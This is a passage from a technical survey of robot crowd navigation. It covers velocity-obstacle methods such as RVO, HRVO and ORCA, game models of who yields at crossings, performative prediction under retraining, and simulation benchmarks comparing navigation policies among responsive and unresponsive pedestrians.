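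They also tested how much this matters by simulating a robot with limited acceleration that crossed a square 25 metres wide among moving obstacles, which avoided each other but ignored the robot. Using ORCA, the successor of RVO, the robot crossed without a collision in 97 per cent of runs with 10 obstacles, 86 per cent with 20 and 67 per cent with 30. The rates were 98, 98 and 85 per cent with an older related method that allows for limited acceleration, and 98, 97 and 89 per cent with AVOCADO, which instead adjusts the assumed share. So each of these two methods removed much of the loss, but not all of it, at least in this simulation.

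Measurement noise has the largest effect at long range. If A misjudges B's sideways speed by 0.1 metres a second when they are five seconds apart, its prediction of B's position when they meet is off by half a metre, which is as much as the first correction gains. Later measurements can correct this, but in a nearly head-on meeting the robots may already have chosen incompatible sides because of the error. One defence is to widen the forbidden set. *Chance constraint based multi agent navigation under uncertainty* (2016) requires a velocity to satisfy the RVO condition with at least a chosen probability, allowing for errors in the robot's own movement and in its sensing.

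In *Fast Reciprocal Collision Avoidance Under Measurement Uncertainty*, Angeris and Shah (2019) prove that robots will not collide even if their estimates of each other's positions are noisy and mutually inconsistent. Their method divides up space instead of velocities. The proof still requires every robot to use the same policy.

People may not be such partners. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 people work in pairs beside a robot in a space 3.5 metres square. By a measure similar to that of Probst and colleagues, people did significantly less to avoid the robot than it did to avoid them. At the Michigan site, where the robot was small, their average contribution was slightly below zero, which means that their movements made collisions marginally more likely. This was a cramped room and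 a robot limited to 0.3 metres a second, so the figures don't carry over to a corridor, but they do count against assuming equal shares. (An attempt to use RVO in Trautman's dining hall also failed.)

### Agents that disagree about sides: the hybrid variant

The same-side theorem applies to agents that stay as close as possible to their current velocity. In practice, agents stay as close as possible to their preferred velocity, which points towards their goal. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues show in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* how this can break the agreement on which side to pass. If A is drifting left but its goal lies to the right, the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one may be on the right, while B expects a pass on the left. A third robot can cause the same problem by blocking the velocity that A would otherwise have chosen. The result is a reciprocal dance,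 which in some arrangements never ends.

The hybrid reciprocal velocity obstacle, or HRVO, requires a larger change in velocity to pass on the wrong side. The software checks which side of the cone's centre line A's current velocity is on. It keeps the reciprocal edge on that side and uses the edge of the full velocity obstacle on the other, so an agent that passes on the wrong side has to do all the avoiding itself. If A in the example is already drifting slightly left, passing on the left takes a change of about 0.1 metres a second, and passing on the right takes about 0.2.

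This discourages passing on the wrong side but does not forbid it. Suppose A swerves right by 0.2 while B, expecting a pass on the left, makes its usual change of 0.1. Their movements partly cancel, and their centres would pass only half a metre apart. The robots then rely on their next plan to correct this. Snape and colleagues accordingly say that the method greatly reduces the dances, and argue that passing on the wrong side is not a stable pattern.

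They tested the three methods on five small robots that had to swap places across a circle. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and commands reached them half a second late on average. With ordinary velocity obstacles, the paths wobbled throughout. With RVO, they wobbled at the start, while the robots settled on which side to pass, and with HRVO they were smooth. To allow for sensor error, the software widened each cone by one standard deviation. About a third of errors in any one direction are larger than that, so this practical compromise doesn't guarantee that the robots will avoid collisions.

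### ORCA: half-planes instead of cones

With many neighbours, the forbidden cones overlap in complicated shapes, and searching the space between them takes time. Van den Berg and colleagues sampled 250 velocities per agent and chose the best. In 2011, van den Berg and others published optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), which replaces each cone with a single straight line. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe ORCA's steps and build their own method on them.

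For each neighbour, the software finds u, the smallest change in relative velocity that would avoid a collision within a set time, the horizon. It assigns half of u to each agent. It then draws a line at right angles to u through the point v<sub>A</sub> + u/2, and permits only the velocities on the far side:

{ v : (v − (v<sub>A</sub> + ½u)) · n ≥ 0 }

Here n points out of the velocity obstacle. Each neighbour contributes one such half-plane, and the permitted velocities are those that lie in all of them. That region has straight edges and no holes, so the software can quickly find the point in it closest to the preferred velocity, a step roboticists call a linear program. A robot can process thousands of neighbours this way in milliseconds.

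In the head-on example with a horizon of 10 seconds, ORCA gives the same answer as RVO, a change of 0.1 metres a second. The two methods differ if, for example, both robots are due to pass on the left but A has a wall directly on its left. RVO's cone still lets A pass on the right, but ORCA's half-plane does not, because its boundary runs along the left edge of the cone and every velocity on the other side is forbidden. The only velocities that avoid the wall and stay within the half-plane have no forward movement, so A stops. This is safe, since B will still swerve, but it is more cautious than necessary.

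### When no velocity is permitted

If a faster robot also comes up behind A, A has to keep moving at 0.5 metres a second or more. A can't both stop and keep moving, so no velocity is permitted. ORCA then looks for the velocity that breaks the constraints by as little as possible, which Martinez-Baselga and colleagues call the "least unsafe" one. If A must never break the wall's constraint, it drives forward at about 0.45 metres a second and violates each of the other two constraints by about 0.05 metres a second. A may still avoid a collision if the others adjust, but no theorem covers this case.

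HRVO instead ignores the furthest neighbour, then the next furthest, until some velocity becomes free. Snape and colleagues simulated agents crossing a circle of fixed size. With 10 agents there were no collisions, with 100 there were 0.18 per time step, and with 1,000 there were 15.

The original RVO software is looser still. It gives each velocity a penalty, equal to its distance from the preferred velocity plus w divided by the time to collision, and picks the velocity with the lowest penalty. The weight w represents how cautious an agent is. If w is 0.3 metres in the head-on example, the penalty at the start is 0.07 for driving straight on and 0.1 for swerving, so the robot drives on. It swerves only once the centres are 2.5 metres apart. A permitted velocity was available throughout, but the software did not have to choose it. The theorems therefore describe an idealised agent, while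 the crowds of up to 1,000 agents in the paper's simulations followed a softer rule.

The newer acceleration-based method has the same problem. If its constraints conflict with each other or with the motor's limits, Gao and colleagues' software lets the robot violate the constraints at a penalty.

### Deadlock among robots that follow one rule

Even when every robot follows the rule and sees perfectly, symmetry can stop them all. If ORCA's horizon is changed to 3 seconds in the earlier head-on meeting, the robots ignore each other until their centres are 7 metres apart. The smallest change that then keeps a collision more than 3 seconds away is a slight reduction in speed, not a swerve, so both slow down a little. The same happens at each new plan, and the robots approach each other more and more slowly. After ten seconds they are about 20 centimetres apart and almost stationary, and neither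 has moved sideways, although there was plenty of room to pass.

With more robots this happens in the middle of a circle. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues placed 10 to 25 simulated robots evenly around a circle and sent each to the opposite side. When all of them used ORCA, they deadlocked and failed in every such setting. Gao and colleagues tested ORCA on a larger circle, with a radius of 10 metres, and it got every robot across in 12.4 seconds with 4 robots, 14.5 with 8 and 22.1 with 12. The two results are compatible, because whether a symmetric group locks up completely or only slows down depends on how much space it has and on small software details, such as whether anything disturbs the symmetry.

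Programmers usually break the symmetry by adding a little random noise to the velocities that each robot perceives, so that one side becomes slightly better than the other. They normally choose the amount by trial and error, and noise is undesirable during a close pass. AVOCADO therefore adds noise while the other agent is far away and reduces it to zero as a collision approaches. With this change, its robots crossed the circle on which robots using ORCA had deadlocked.

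A fixed rule can do the same job without randomness. In the method of Gao and colleagues, each robot uses its position and velocity relative to the other robot to work out which side it is already going to pass on, and commits to that side. Both robots get the same answer because swapping their roles reverses both the relative position and the relative velocity, and the two reversals cancel. In an exact tie, both choose left. This convention works because every robot follows it. The time to cross the circle rose from 12.4 to 13.0 to 13.3 seconds as the number of robots tripled. Groups of up to 1,000 simulated robots also got across, as did six real ones. Another approach, VR-ORCA, varies each robot's share of responsibility according to where its neighbours are.

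Robots can collide even when they all run identical software. The same circle tests included SICNav, a planner designed for one robot among people. It predicts that everyone else will respond as ORCA would, because researchers often use ORCA to model pedestrians. SICNav succeeded in 92 per cent of runs when it controlled a single robot among the 30 obstacles that ignored it. When every robot on the circle ran SICNav, there were collisions in the tests with 4, 8 and 12 robots. Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because each robot expected the others to follow ORCA, when they were running SICNav too. "The same rule" in the theorems therefore has to mean a rule whose assumption about the partner is true when the partner also follows it. Unlike SICNav, RVO with equal shares meets that condition.

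Noise and passing conventions settle which side each robot takes, but this helps only if there is room to pass. In a corridor 1.5 metres wide, the two robots in the example cannot get past each other on either side. One has to back out, but both stand still because zero is the permitted velocity closest to the one each prefers. Nothing in these methods makes either robot reverse. The robots need a priority rule or a planner above the avoidance software that can send one of them another way.

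## Game models of giving way when each side learns

When a doorway is wide enough for only one agent, two agents can't pass by each moving partly aside, so one has to go first. Game theorists describe this as a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. In each round, both agents choose at the same moment whether to yield or go. An agent that yields loses 1 point for the delay. An agent that goes loses nothing if the other yields, but if both go, they collide and each loses 100.

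| Your choice | Your cost if the other yields | Your cost if the other goes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 1 | 1 |
| Go | 0 | 100 |

If you expect the other agent to go with probability q, going costs you 100q on average and yielding costs you 1. Going is better if q is below 0.01, and yielding is better if it is above. When both agents go with probability 0.01, neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It is a mixed equilibrium because the agents choose at random, and it is the only equilibrium in which two identical agents behave identically. Both yield in 98 per cent of rounds, only one goes in about 2 per cent, and they collide in one round in 10,000.

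Two rational, cautious agents spend nearly all their time waiting for each other. If the penalty for a collision is 10,000 instead of 100, each agent goes in only one of every 10,000 rounds. Trautman's non-cooperative planner froze because it ignored people's responses, but these agents wait even though they take each other's responses fully into account.

The 98 per cent applies to agents that consider one round at a time. If they know that they will face the same choice again whenever both yield, yielding has a higher expected loss, so they go more often. Let q be the probability that the other agent goes, and V the expected loss over the whole encounter. Going has an expected loss of 100q, and yielding has one of 1 + (1 − q)V. At equilibrium both equal V, which gives q = 0.1 and V = 10. Both agents then yield in 81 per cent of rounds, and one encounter in 19 ends in a collision.

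### Priority and replying to the last move

A priority rule prevents both collisions and standoffs. Suppose both agents know that whoever comes from the right goes first. The agent with priority then loses 0 and the other loses 1. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because the agent with priority would lose 1 instead of 0, and the other would lose 100 instead of 1. If each has priority half the time, the average loss is 0.5, compared with 1 in the one-round mixed equilibrium. The agents do have to trust the rule, because the one with priority should go only if it thinks there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the other will misread or ignore it.

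Without a rule, the agents might learn from experience, most simply by choosing the best reply to the other's last move. If both yielded last time, each expects the other to yield again, so both go and collide. Each then expects the other to go, so both yield, and the cycle repeats forever with an average loss of 50.5 per round. This is the same fault as oscillation under velocity obstacles. It disappears if the agents take turns revising their choices, or if each randomly keeps its previous choice half the time, since eventually only one will switch.

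Learning from the other agent's whole record does not always prevent collisions. An agent that learns this way goes whenever the other has gone in fewer than 1 per cent of past rounds. Two identical agents with identical records always go in the same rounds, so they collide about once every 100 rounds. Each goes about as often as in the mixed equilibrium, but they collide about 100 times as often.

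### Agents that always yield

If one agent always yields, its partner should always go. In a single encounter this does little harm, since it works like a fixed priority rule. It does more harm when the yielding agent meets a steady stream of partners. Suppose pedestrians arrive at random at a crossing and a car waits for a gap of five seconds. If one pedestrian arrives every five seconds on average, the car waits about four seconds. With one every two seconds it waits 17 seconds, and with one every second it waits more than two minutes.

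*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies game theory to driverless cars at pedestrian crossings. Human drivers usually stop, but The Register (2016) explains that pedestrians hold back because they know a driver might run them over. With driverless cars, pedestrians know that the car will defer to them, or will find this out when they meet one. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, the model suggests that pedestrians will be able to act with impunity. This could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, but it would also slow the cars down and make them less attractive to buy. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a post introducing the article, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050.

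The result depends on pedestrians being able to recognise a driverless car, as The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* points out. Suppose they can't, and that human drivers refuse to yield one time in ten. With the costs above, stepping out pays only if the chance of meeting a car that won't stop is below 1 per cent, so more than 90 per cent of the cars would have to be driverless. If pedestrians can tell the cars apart, they can exploit the very first one. (Whether people do this to real driverless cars is a matter for observation, which comes later.)

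### Sequential chicken

A car that always yields gives pedestrians no reason to let it pass. In 2018 Fox, Camara and colleagues proposed a model called sequential chicken, in which the car keeps a small chance of not yielding. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) explains the model and tests it with a real vehicle.

A pedestrian and a car approach the point where their paths cross. The model divides both paths into squares, and on each turn each side moves one square or two. It measures all losses in seconds, so a crash counts as the amount of time someone would give up to avoid it. The software works backwards from the crossing point and solves a small game of chicken for every pair of positions, using the value of the games that follow as the payoffs. In the solution, both sides choose at random, and the probability of slowing down on each turn rises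 towards one half as they get closer. The chance that one of them has slowed down keeps growing but never reaches certainty. Once one slows and the other does not, the faster one goes first.

No designer wants a car that sometimes carries out a threat to collide. Soni and Fox suggest that the threat of coming uncomfortably close could replace it. If the penalty for both going is 3 instead of 100 in the one-round game, each goes a third of the time. Both then wait in 44 per cent of rounds instead of 98 per cent, but they come uncomfortably close in 11 per cent.

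Researchers have fitted the model to people's behaviour several times. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes laboratory experiments in which Camara and colleagues asked pedestrians to play the game. Soni and Fox list experiments that used board games, walking and virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit the participants. The model fitted each time, but people behaved as if a crash were much less bad for them than one would expect.

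In the 2026 test, 27 people each crossed the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second, and the participants had to place one foot in each floor tile, which slowed them by a similar ratio. A passenger could cut the power at any time. The model closely matched how often people slowed down between 4 metres and 1 metre from the crossing point. In the best fit, a crash was only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the vehicle's software had assumed 100. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts, but this doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter kept moving the vehicle's starting point to make the contests close.

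A cost of 3 seconds may reflect discomfort at a near miss or trust in the passenger. The passenger made three emergency stops, and each time the participant admitted to testing the passenger and said they would have been less aggressive without this protection. The safety measure therefore changed how participants played the game.

In the mixed equilibrium of the one-round game, the side that would lose more in a crash is, oddly, the one more likely to go. If the pedestrian loses 100 in a crash and the car only 10, the pedestrian goes with probability 0.1 and the car with probability 0.01, because each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding. Soni and Fox report the opposite for an extended version of sequential chicken, in which a stronger agent yields less often. Because the two versions disagree, neither is a safe guide to who will give way.

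### Mixed strategies in a crowd

Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, apply the same idea to whole paths. Their planner gives each agent, including the robot, a probability distribution over the paths it might take if nobody else were there. It then assumes that each agent wants to keep its risk of collision low while staying close to that original distribution. The best reply to everyone else is

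p<sub>i</sub>(s) ∝ p′<sub>i</sub>(s) · exp(−R<sub>i</sub>(s))

Here p′<sub>i</sub>(s) is the original probability that agent i takes path s, and R<sub>i</sub>(s) is the expected risk of that path, given the other agents' current distributions. The software applies this formula to one agent after another until the distributions stop changing. Sun and colleagues prove that the process converges to a Nash equilibrium. It can't fall into the cycle described earlier because only one agent changes at a time, and every change lowers the same total, which is the sum of all the risks between pairs of agents and all the departures from the original distributions.

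For example, a robot and a woman meet head-on in a corridor and can pass on the north or the south side. The risk score is 4 if they take the same side and 0 if they take different sides. The robot has no preference, and the woman very slightly prefers the north side.

| Update | Robot goes north | Woman goes north |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 46% | 60% |
| 2 | 31% | 83% |
| 3 | 7% | 97% |
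| 4 | 2% | 98% |

The robot's computer runs all four updates between two measurements, so, as with Trautman's planner, the rise from 52 to 98 per cent comes from the assumption of cooperation, not from anything the woman did. If both start at exactly 50 per cent, the formula leaves them there. The robot follows the average of its possible paths, which in that case runs straight down the middle. Random sampling or the next measurement would normally break the tie.

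The results are mixed. In 100 simulated crossings of a circle with five pedestrians who followed ORCA, the planner came too close to someone in 18 per cent of runs. A robot that used ORCA never did, but it took 10.1 seconds on average instead of 8.3, and it had the advantage of following the same rule as the pedestrians. In 33 scenes replayed from recordings of real crowds, the planner collided with a pedestrian once and always reached its goal. ORCA had 15 collisions, and the planner's software without the game model had 37. Recorded pedestrians can't respond to a robot, so the planner's assumption that they would cooperate was wrong throughout. Sun and colleagues credit frequent replanning for the good result.

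The planner is also fast, taking about 11 milliseconds per plan with four agents, compared with 509 for the faster of two general-purpose game solvers. A four-legged robot running it completed ten trips among 4 to 10 people without colliding or freezing. The people had been told to treat it as "a walking person or dog", and no other planner was tested this way, so the trips show that the method runs on a real robot but not that it beats the alternatives.

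### Learning from a partner who is also learning

The usual guarantees of machine learning require that a model receive the same kind of data in use as in training. But when engineers retrain a robot, the data record how people responded to its previous software. When a new version behaves differently, people respond differently too.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. A single agent will find the best policy under modest conditions, but several agents with partly conflicting goals can end up in cycles. Another example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the US stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading algorithms made the crash worse but did not cause it. The report also discusses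 chaos, in which tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. Mathematicians have proved that chaos occurs in many simple models of learning, though in 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among the most advanced AI systems.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models that change the behaviour they predict. A model with parameters θ produces data with the distribution D(θ), and retraining chooses the model that would have had the smallest average loss ℓ on that data:

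θ<sub>t+1</sub> = arg min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>z∼D(θ<sub>t</sub>)</sub> ℓ(z; θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Whether repeated retraining reaches a stable model depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing.

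If the model predicts a single number and the loss is the squared error, γ and β are equal, so the theorem requires the data to shift by less than the prediction does. Suppose a robot's software predicts the share of the avoiding movement that people will make, and the robot does the rest. People learn to do more when the robot does less, and their actual share is 0.2 plus half the predicted share. If the first prediction is 0.8, people do 0.6. Retraining changes the prediction to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45, and it eventually settles at 0.4. Until then, the robot and the people together do too little, falling short of the necessary movement by 20 per cent with the first version, 10 per cent with the second and 5 per cent with the third. The theorem guarantees that the predictions will settle, but not that the robot and the people will avoid collisions before they do.

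If outcomes respond more strongly to forecasts, retraining may never settle. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast. For instance, an app might forecast a traffic jam, so drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. After retraining, the app forecasts a clear road, everyone takes it, and there is a jam. The forecasts keep alternating this way forever, and each one is completely wrong. The best forecast is a probability of one half, which is off by only half each time.

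A stable outcome can still be a bad one. Suppose a robot yields at a doorway whenever its model predicts that people will push ahead, and goes whenever the model predicts that they will wait. Once people learn this, they push ahead if the robot yields and wait if it goes, so the new data confirm whichever prediction the model made. Both predictions are stable and perfectly accurate, but a robot that always predicts pushing never goes first. An engineer who checks only prediction accuracy will not notice that people are exploiting the robot.

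### Several learners at once

When several models learn at once, each one's training data depend on all the models. Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (*Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, 2022) give the example of competing map apps, whose travel-time forecasts together affect how long journeys take. They prove that repeated retraining converges if the models' combined influence on the data is weak enough, but this condition becomes harder to meet as more models are added.

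Suppose each extra minute in one app's forecast keeps enough drivers away to shorten the actual journey by 0.3 minutes. If a single app starts 10 minutes away from the stable forecast, retraining reduces the gap to 3 minutes and then to 0.9, and the error changes direction each time. With three identical apps, the gap shrinks by only a tenth each time, from 10 to 9 to 8.1. With four, it grows from 10 to 12 to 14.4, even though no app has become worse at forecasting and each would have been stable if tested alone.

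Smaller steps help. If each of the four apps moves only halfway to its newly fitted forecast, the gap falls from 10 minutes to 1 after a single retraining. But with ten apps, the forecasts never settle, even with half steps. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove a more general version for learners that all predict the same outcome. The learners converge if they take small enough steps, but for any fixed step size there are settings where adding enough learners produces chaos. In their model a stable combination always exists and is also the best one, but the learners can fail to reach it.

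Searching directly for a stable model may be impractical, because finding one becomes computationally hard once predictions influence behaviour strongly enough (*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, 2026). Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by using a random mixture of models. They consider "no regret" learning methods, which in the long run do at least as well on average as the best single model would have done on the same data. Choosing at random among all the models such a method has produced is stable, however people respond and however many learners there are. In the traffic example, it is enough to retrain on the whole history instead of only the latest data. The forecasts then approach one half, which is also the best forecast.

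This is a strong theorem, but its definition of stability allows collisions. Two agents playing chicken satisfy the definition if both go in one round out of 199 and each goes alone in 99 of the others. Each agent's average loss is then 1, the same as if it had always yielded. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest possible loss.

The comparison with other models also treats the data as fixed. If a robot has always yielded and people have always gone, yielding looks right because, based on the record, going would have caused a collision every time. But people might have learned to wait if the robot had sometimes gone, and the record can't show this.

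### What the models leave out

All the versions of chicken above assume that both players have noticed each other. Suppose instead that one pedestrian in 50 is looking at a phone and walks on regardless. The robot's average loss from going is then at least 2, which is more than its loss from yielding, so it should always yield unless it can tell which pedestrians have noticed it. The other 49 can then exploit it, because a designer who protects inattentive pedestrians gives up the threat of going that would have restrained the attentive ones.

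Sequential chicken also leaves out steering, stopping completely and every signal except speed, all of which people use to settle who goes first. The equilibrium calculations assume that each side knows how bad a delay or a crash would be for the other, although a delay matters more to someone late for a train than to someone out for a stroll. None of the models includes a fine for pushing in or a driver's fear of prosecution, which can change the payoffs even when nothing on the road changes.

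The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models came before it. But people remember how a robot used to behave. If it has yielded for a year and an update makes it more assertive overnight, the people it meets the next morning will still expect it to stop. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend on the whole history of models, but their guarantee concerns the average over many rounds, and the first day after the update may be the most dangerous.

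## Simulation tests with pedestrians who do or do not respond

Training a robot among real people would risk collisions, so most crowd-navigation software learns in simulation, and researchers usually compare methods there too. The way the simulated pedestrians are programmed to walk largely determines whether they make way for the robot.

### Training and scoring a robot in a simulated crowd

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, introduced CrowdNav, a simulator that many later studies have used. The simulated people start on a circle with a radius of 4 metres and walk to the opposite side, so they all meet near the middle. The robot has to cross the circle too. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning chooses its movements. The robot gains 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 0.25 for hitting someone, and loses up to 0.1 for coming within 20 centimetres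 of someone. After about 10,000 training runs, Chen and colleagues tested the robot on 500 new runs and counted how often it arrived, hit someone or ran out of time.

The points determine how much risk the robot learns to take. Suppose it can either try a narrow gap or never arrive. With these values, and ignoring the smaller terms, trying is worthwhile if it succeeds more than one time in five. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (2022) gives 10 points for arriving and deducts 20 for a collision, which raises the threshold to two in three.

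The simulated people usually follow either ORCA, in which each agent makes half of the avoiding movement, or a social force model, which treats people as particles attracted to their destinations and repelled by other people and walls, more strongly the closer they get. Under both rules, pedestrians cooperate with the robot if they react to it as they do to each other. An ORCA pedestrian makes its half of the movement whenever it can, and a social-force pedestrian moves away from whatever approaches it, so a robot can clear a path by driving at people. Chen and colleagues used ORCA to move the pedestrians and to generate the 3,000 demonstrations from which the robot first learned. ORCA was also one of the methods they compared with their own.

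### Visible and invisible robots

Chen and colleagues tested each method in two settings. In the visible setting, the simulated people avoid the robot as they avoid each other, and in the invisible setting they avoid only each other. A robot using ORCA succeeded in 99 per cent of runs when it was visible, but when it was invisible it succeeded in 43 per cent and hit someone in the other 57 per cent. The success rate of an older learned method that considers one neighbour at a time fell from 94 to 78 per cent. Chen and colleagues' best policy succeeded in practically every run in both settings.

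The small circle probably contributed to these collisions, because everyone converges at the same time and the robot has little time to correct its course. ORCA did much better among the unresponsive obstacles in Gao and colleagues' larger square.

Many researchers now train robots in the invisible setting. The 2022 paper explains that a visible robot might learn to force everyone to yield and still collect a high reward. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) gives the same reason. It also counts leaving the 12-metre square as a collision, because a popular version of the simulator let the robot avoid the crowd by going round the outside.

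Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, measured how much a policy comes to rely on people stepping aside. They trained robots in one setting and tested them in both, with 20 people in the square. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| People during training | Collisions when people ignore the robot | Collisions when people avoid the robot |
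|---|---|---|
| Avoided the robot | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| Ignored the robot | 2.9% | 0.1% |

Robots trained among simulated pedestrians who avoided them performed almost perfectly with such pedestrians, but worse with pedestrians who did not avoid them. Robots trained among pedestrians who ignored them did well in both settings. Yao and colleagues did not compare travel times in these tests, so it is unknown how much this caution slowed the robots. In their main tests, their robot's travel time averaged about 17.5 seconds, compared with about 13 for some less cautious learned methods.

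Training with cooperative partners does not always make an agent depend on cooperation. In *Towards Optimally Decentralized Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), six robots that had trained only with others using the same policy steered round two robots that drove straight at a fixed speed. But this was a demonstration, so it gives no failure rate.

The rule that moves the pedestrians also affects scores in other ways. In Yao and colleagues' tests, an ORCA robot succeeded in 68 per cent of runs among ORCA pedestrians, 93 per cent among social-force pedestrians and 49 per cent when the pedestrians walked in tight groups. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which type of crowd the robot was tested in.

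### The same robots in both kinds of crowd

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods in the same scenes, both with people who responded to the robot and with people who did not. One set of scenes came from recordings of real pedestrians and averaged about seven people. In the unresponsive version, the people repeated their recorded paths whatever the robot did. In the responsive version, they had the same starting points and destinations, but ORCA controlled their movement and they avoided the robot. The second set had about 20 computer-generated people walking in two opposite streams. In its unresponsive version, everyone walked straight ahead at a constant speed.

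HiCrowd looks for a group heading roughly the robot's way and follows it. "Steering only" is HiCrowd's movement controller without the group-following part, and it predicts that everyone will keep their present velocity. CrowdAttn is the method from the 2022 paper, and SARL is one of Chen and colleagues' methods. Each method had 500 runs in each version, and a run failed if the robot hit someone or took more than three times as long as a straight trip. The standstill columns give the share of time the robot was stationary, Zhu and colleagues' measure of freezing.

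| Scenes | Method | Success, people react | Standstill, people react | Success, people don't react | Collisions, people don't react | Standstill, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | HiCrowd | 100% | 0.1% | 88% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Recorded | Steering only | 98% | 1.0% | 76% | 9% | 5.6% |
| Recorded | CrowdAttn | 100% | 0.8% | 55% | 44% | 0.5% |
| Recorded | ORCA | 77% | 1.3% | 61% | 26% | 4.4% |
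| Recorded | SARL | 78% | 5.1% | 24% | 71% | 1.4% |
| Generated | HiCrowd | 100% | 0.0% | 99% | 1% | 0.0% |
| Generated | Steering only | 100% | 0.8% | 91% | 9% | 2.3% |
| Generated | CrowdAttn | 96% | 1.7% | 85% | 12% | 1.9% |
| Generated | ORCA | 97% | 0.2% | 75% | 23% | 0.2% |
| Generated | SARL | 85% | 0.3% | 45% | 50% | 4.0% |

When people reacted to the robot, no method hit anyone in either set of scenes, and every failure was a timeout. A developer who tested only with reacting people would have found CrowdAttn as safe as HiCrowd. In the replayed recordings, where people could not react, CrowdAttn hit someone in 44 per cent of runs and HiCrowd in 12 per cent. CrowdAttn had been trained among simulated people who ignored it, so such training does not prevent collisions in every kind of unresponsive crowd.

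The steering-only robot had the fewest collisions in the replayed recordings, but it also stood still the most and ran out of time in 15 per cent of runs. This fits Trautman and Krause's argument, because the robot plans as if nobody will respond.

The standstill figures understate freezing in the broader sense, which includes needless detours. In the recorded scenes with people who reacted, the ORCA robot timed out in 23 per cent of runs, although it stood still only 1.3 per cent of the time. Its average path was 40 metres, against 19 metres for HiCrowd. Collisions also distort the figures, because they end the run before the robot can get stuck. This may be why SARL stood still less in the replayed recordings, where it hit someone in most runs.

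HiCrowd probably does well among unresponsive people because it doesn't need them to yield. It can use the room that oncoming people in the recordings made for the group in front of it. HiCrowd also had advantages over CrowdAttn. It had trained on thousands of episodes from the same two datasets, whereas CrowdAttn's policy was pre-trained for a robot that can move in any direction, and Zhu and colleagues had to convert its commands for one that has to turn first.

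HiCrowd later made 20 crossings of a busy science museum without significant problems such as collisions or freezing. But the robot drove itself only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making way for the supervisor.

### Two opposite errors

Simulated people who respond to robots make aggressive robots look better than they are. Suppose a robot drives straight at the four people walking abreast in the corridor from Trautman's problem. If the simulation always makes them respond, they move apart and the run counts as a success. Zhu and colleagues describe a run in which CrowdAttn drove into an oncoming stream of people and forced groups to split up. Nobody was hit, so the collision rate does not reflect this disruption.

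Replaying recorded people causes the opposite error, penalising robots that rely on reasonable cooperation. The four recorded people in the corridor can't part, even if the real people would have made room for a robot. If a robot slowly approaches the middle and expects them to part, the test will count a collision against it. A replayed person can even walk into a robot that has stopped.

*SocNavBench* (2021), a test that uses replayed pedestrians, defends the choice by arguing that making people leave their preferred paths is a sign of poor navigation. In a hospital, for example, a robot carrying laundry should give way to everyone. On this view, hitting a replayed person means that the robot needed someone to move. Counting these collisions is a reasonable test of how much a robot imposes on people, but a poor estimate of how often it would hit real people. The paper accepts that real-world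 experiments are still necessary.

In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated crowds of 20 people in which none, 5 or 10 avoided the robot. A robot using ORCA hit someone in 24.4 per cent of runs when nobody avoided it, 15.2 per cent when 5 people did, and 7.2 per cent when 10 did. Its collision rate fell by more than two thirds even though its software had not changed.

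Shi and colleagues' own robot uses people's recent movements to estimate who is cooperative, and keeps a smaller distance from those people. Its collision rate fell from 11.6 per cent with no cooperative people to 2.8 per cent with ten. But CrowdAttn (which they call GST-RL) had a slightly lower collision rate when no one was cooperative, at 10 per cent, and spent half as much time too close to people. Shi and colleagues' robot also learned to recognise cooperation by training with simulated pedestrians, and real people may show it differently.

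### A stopped robot that people walk into

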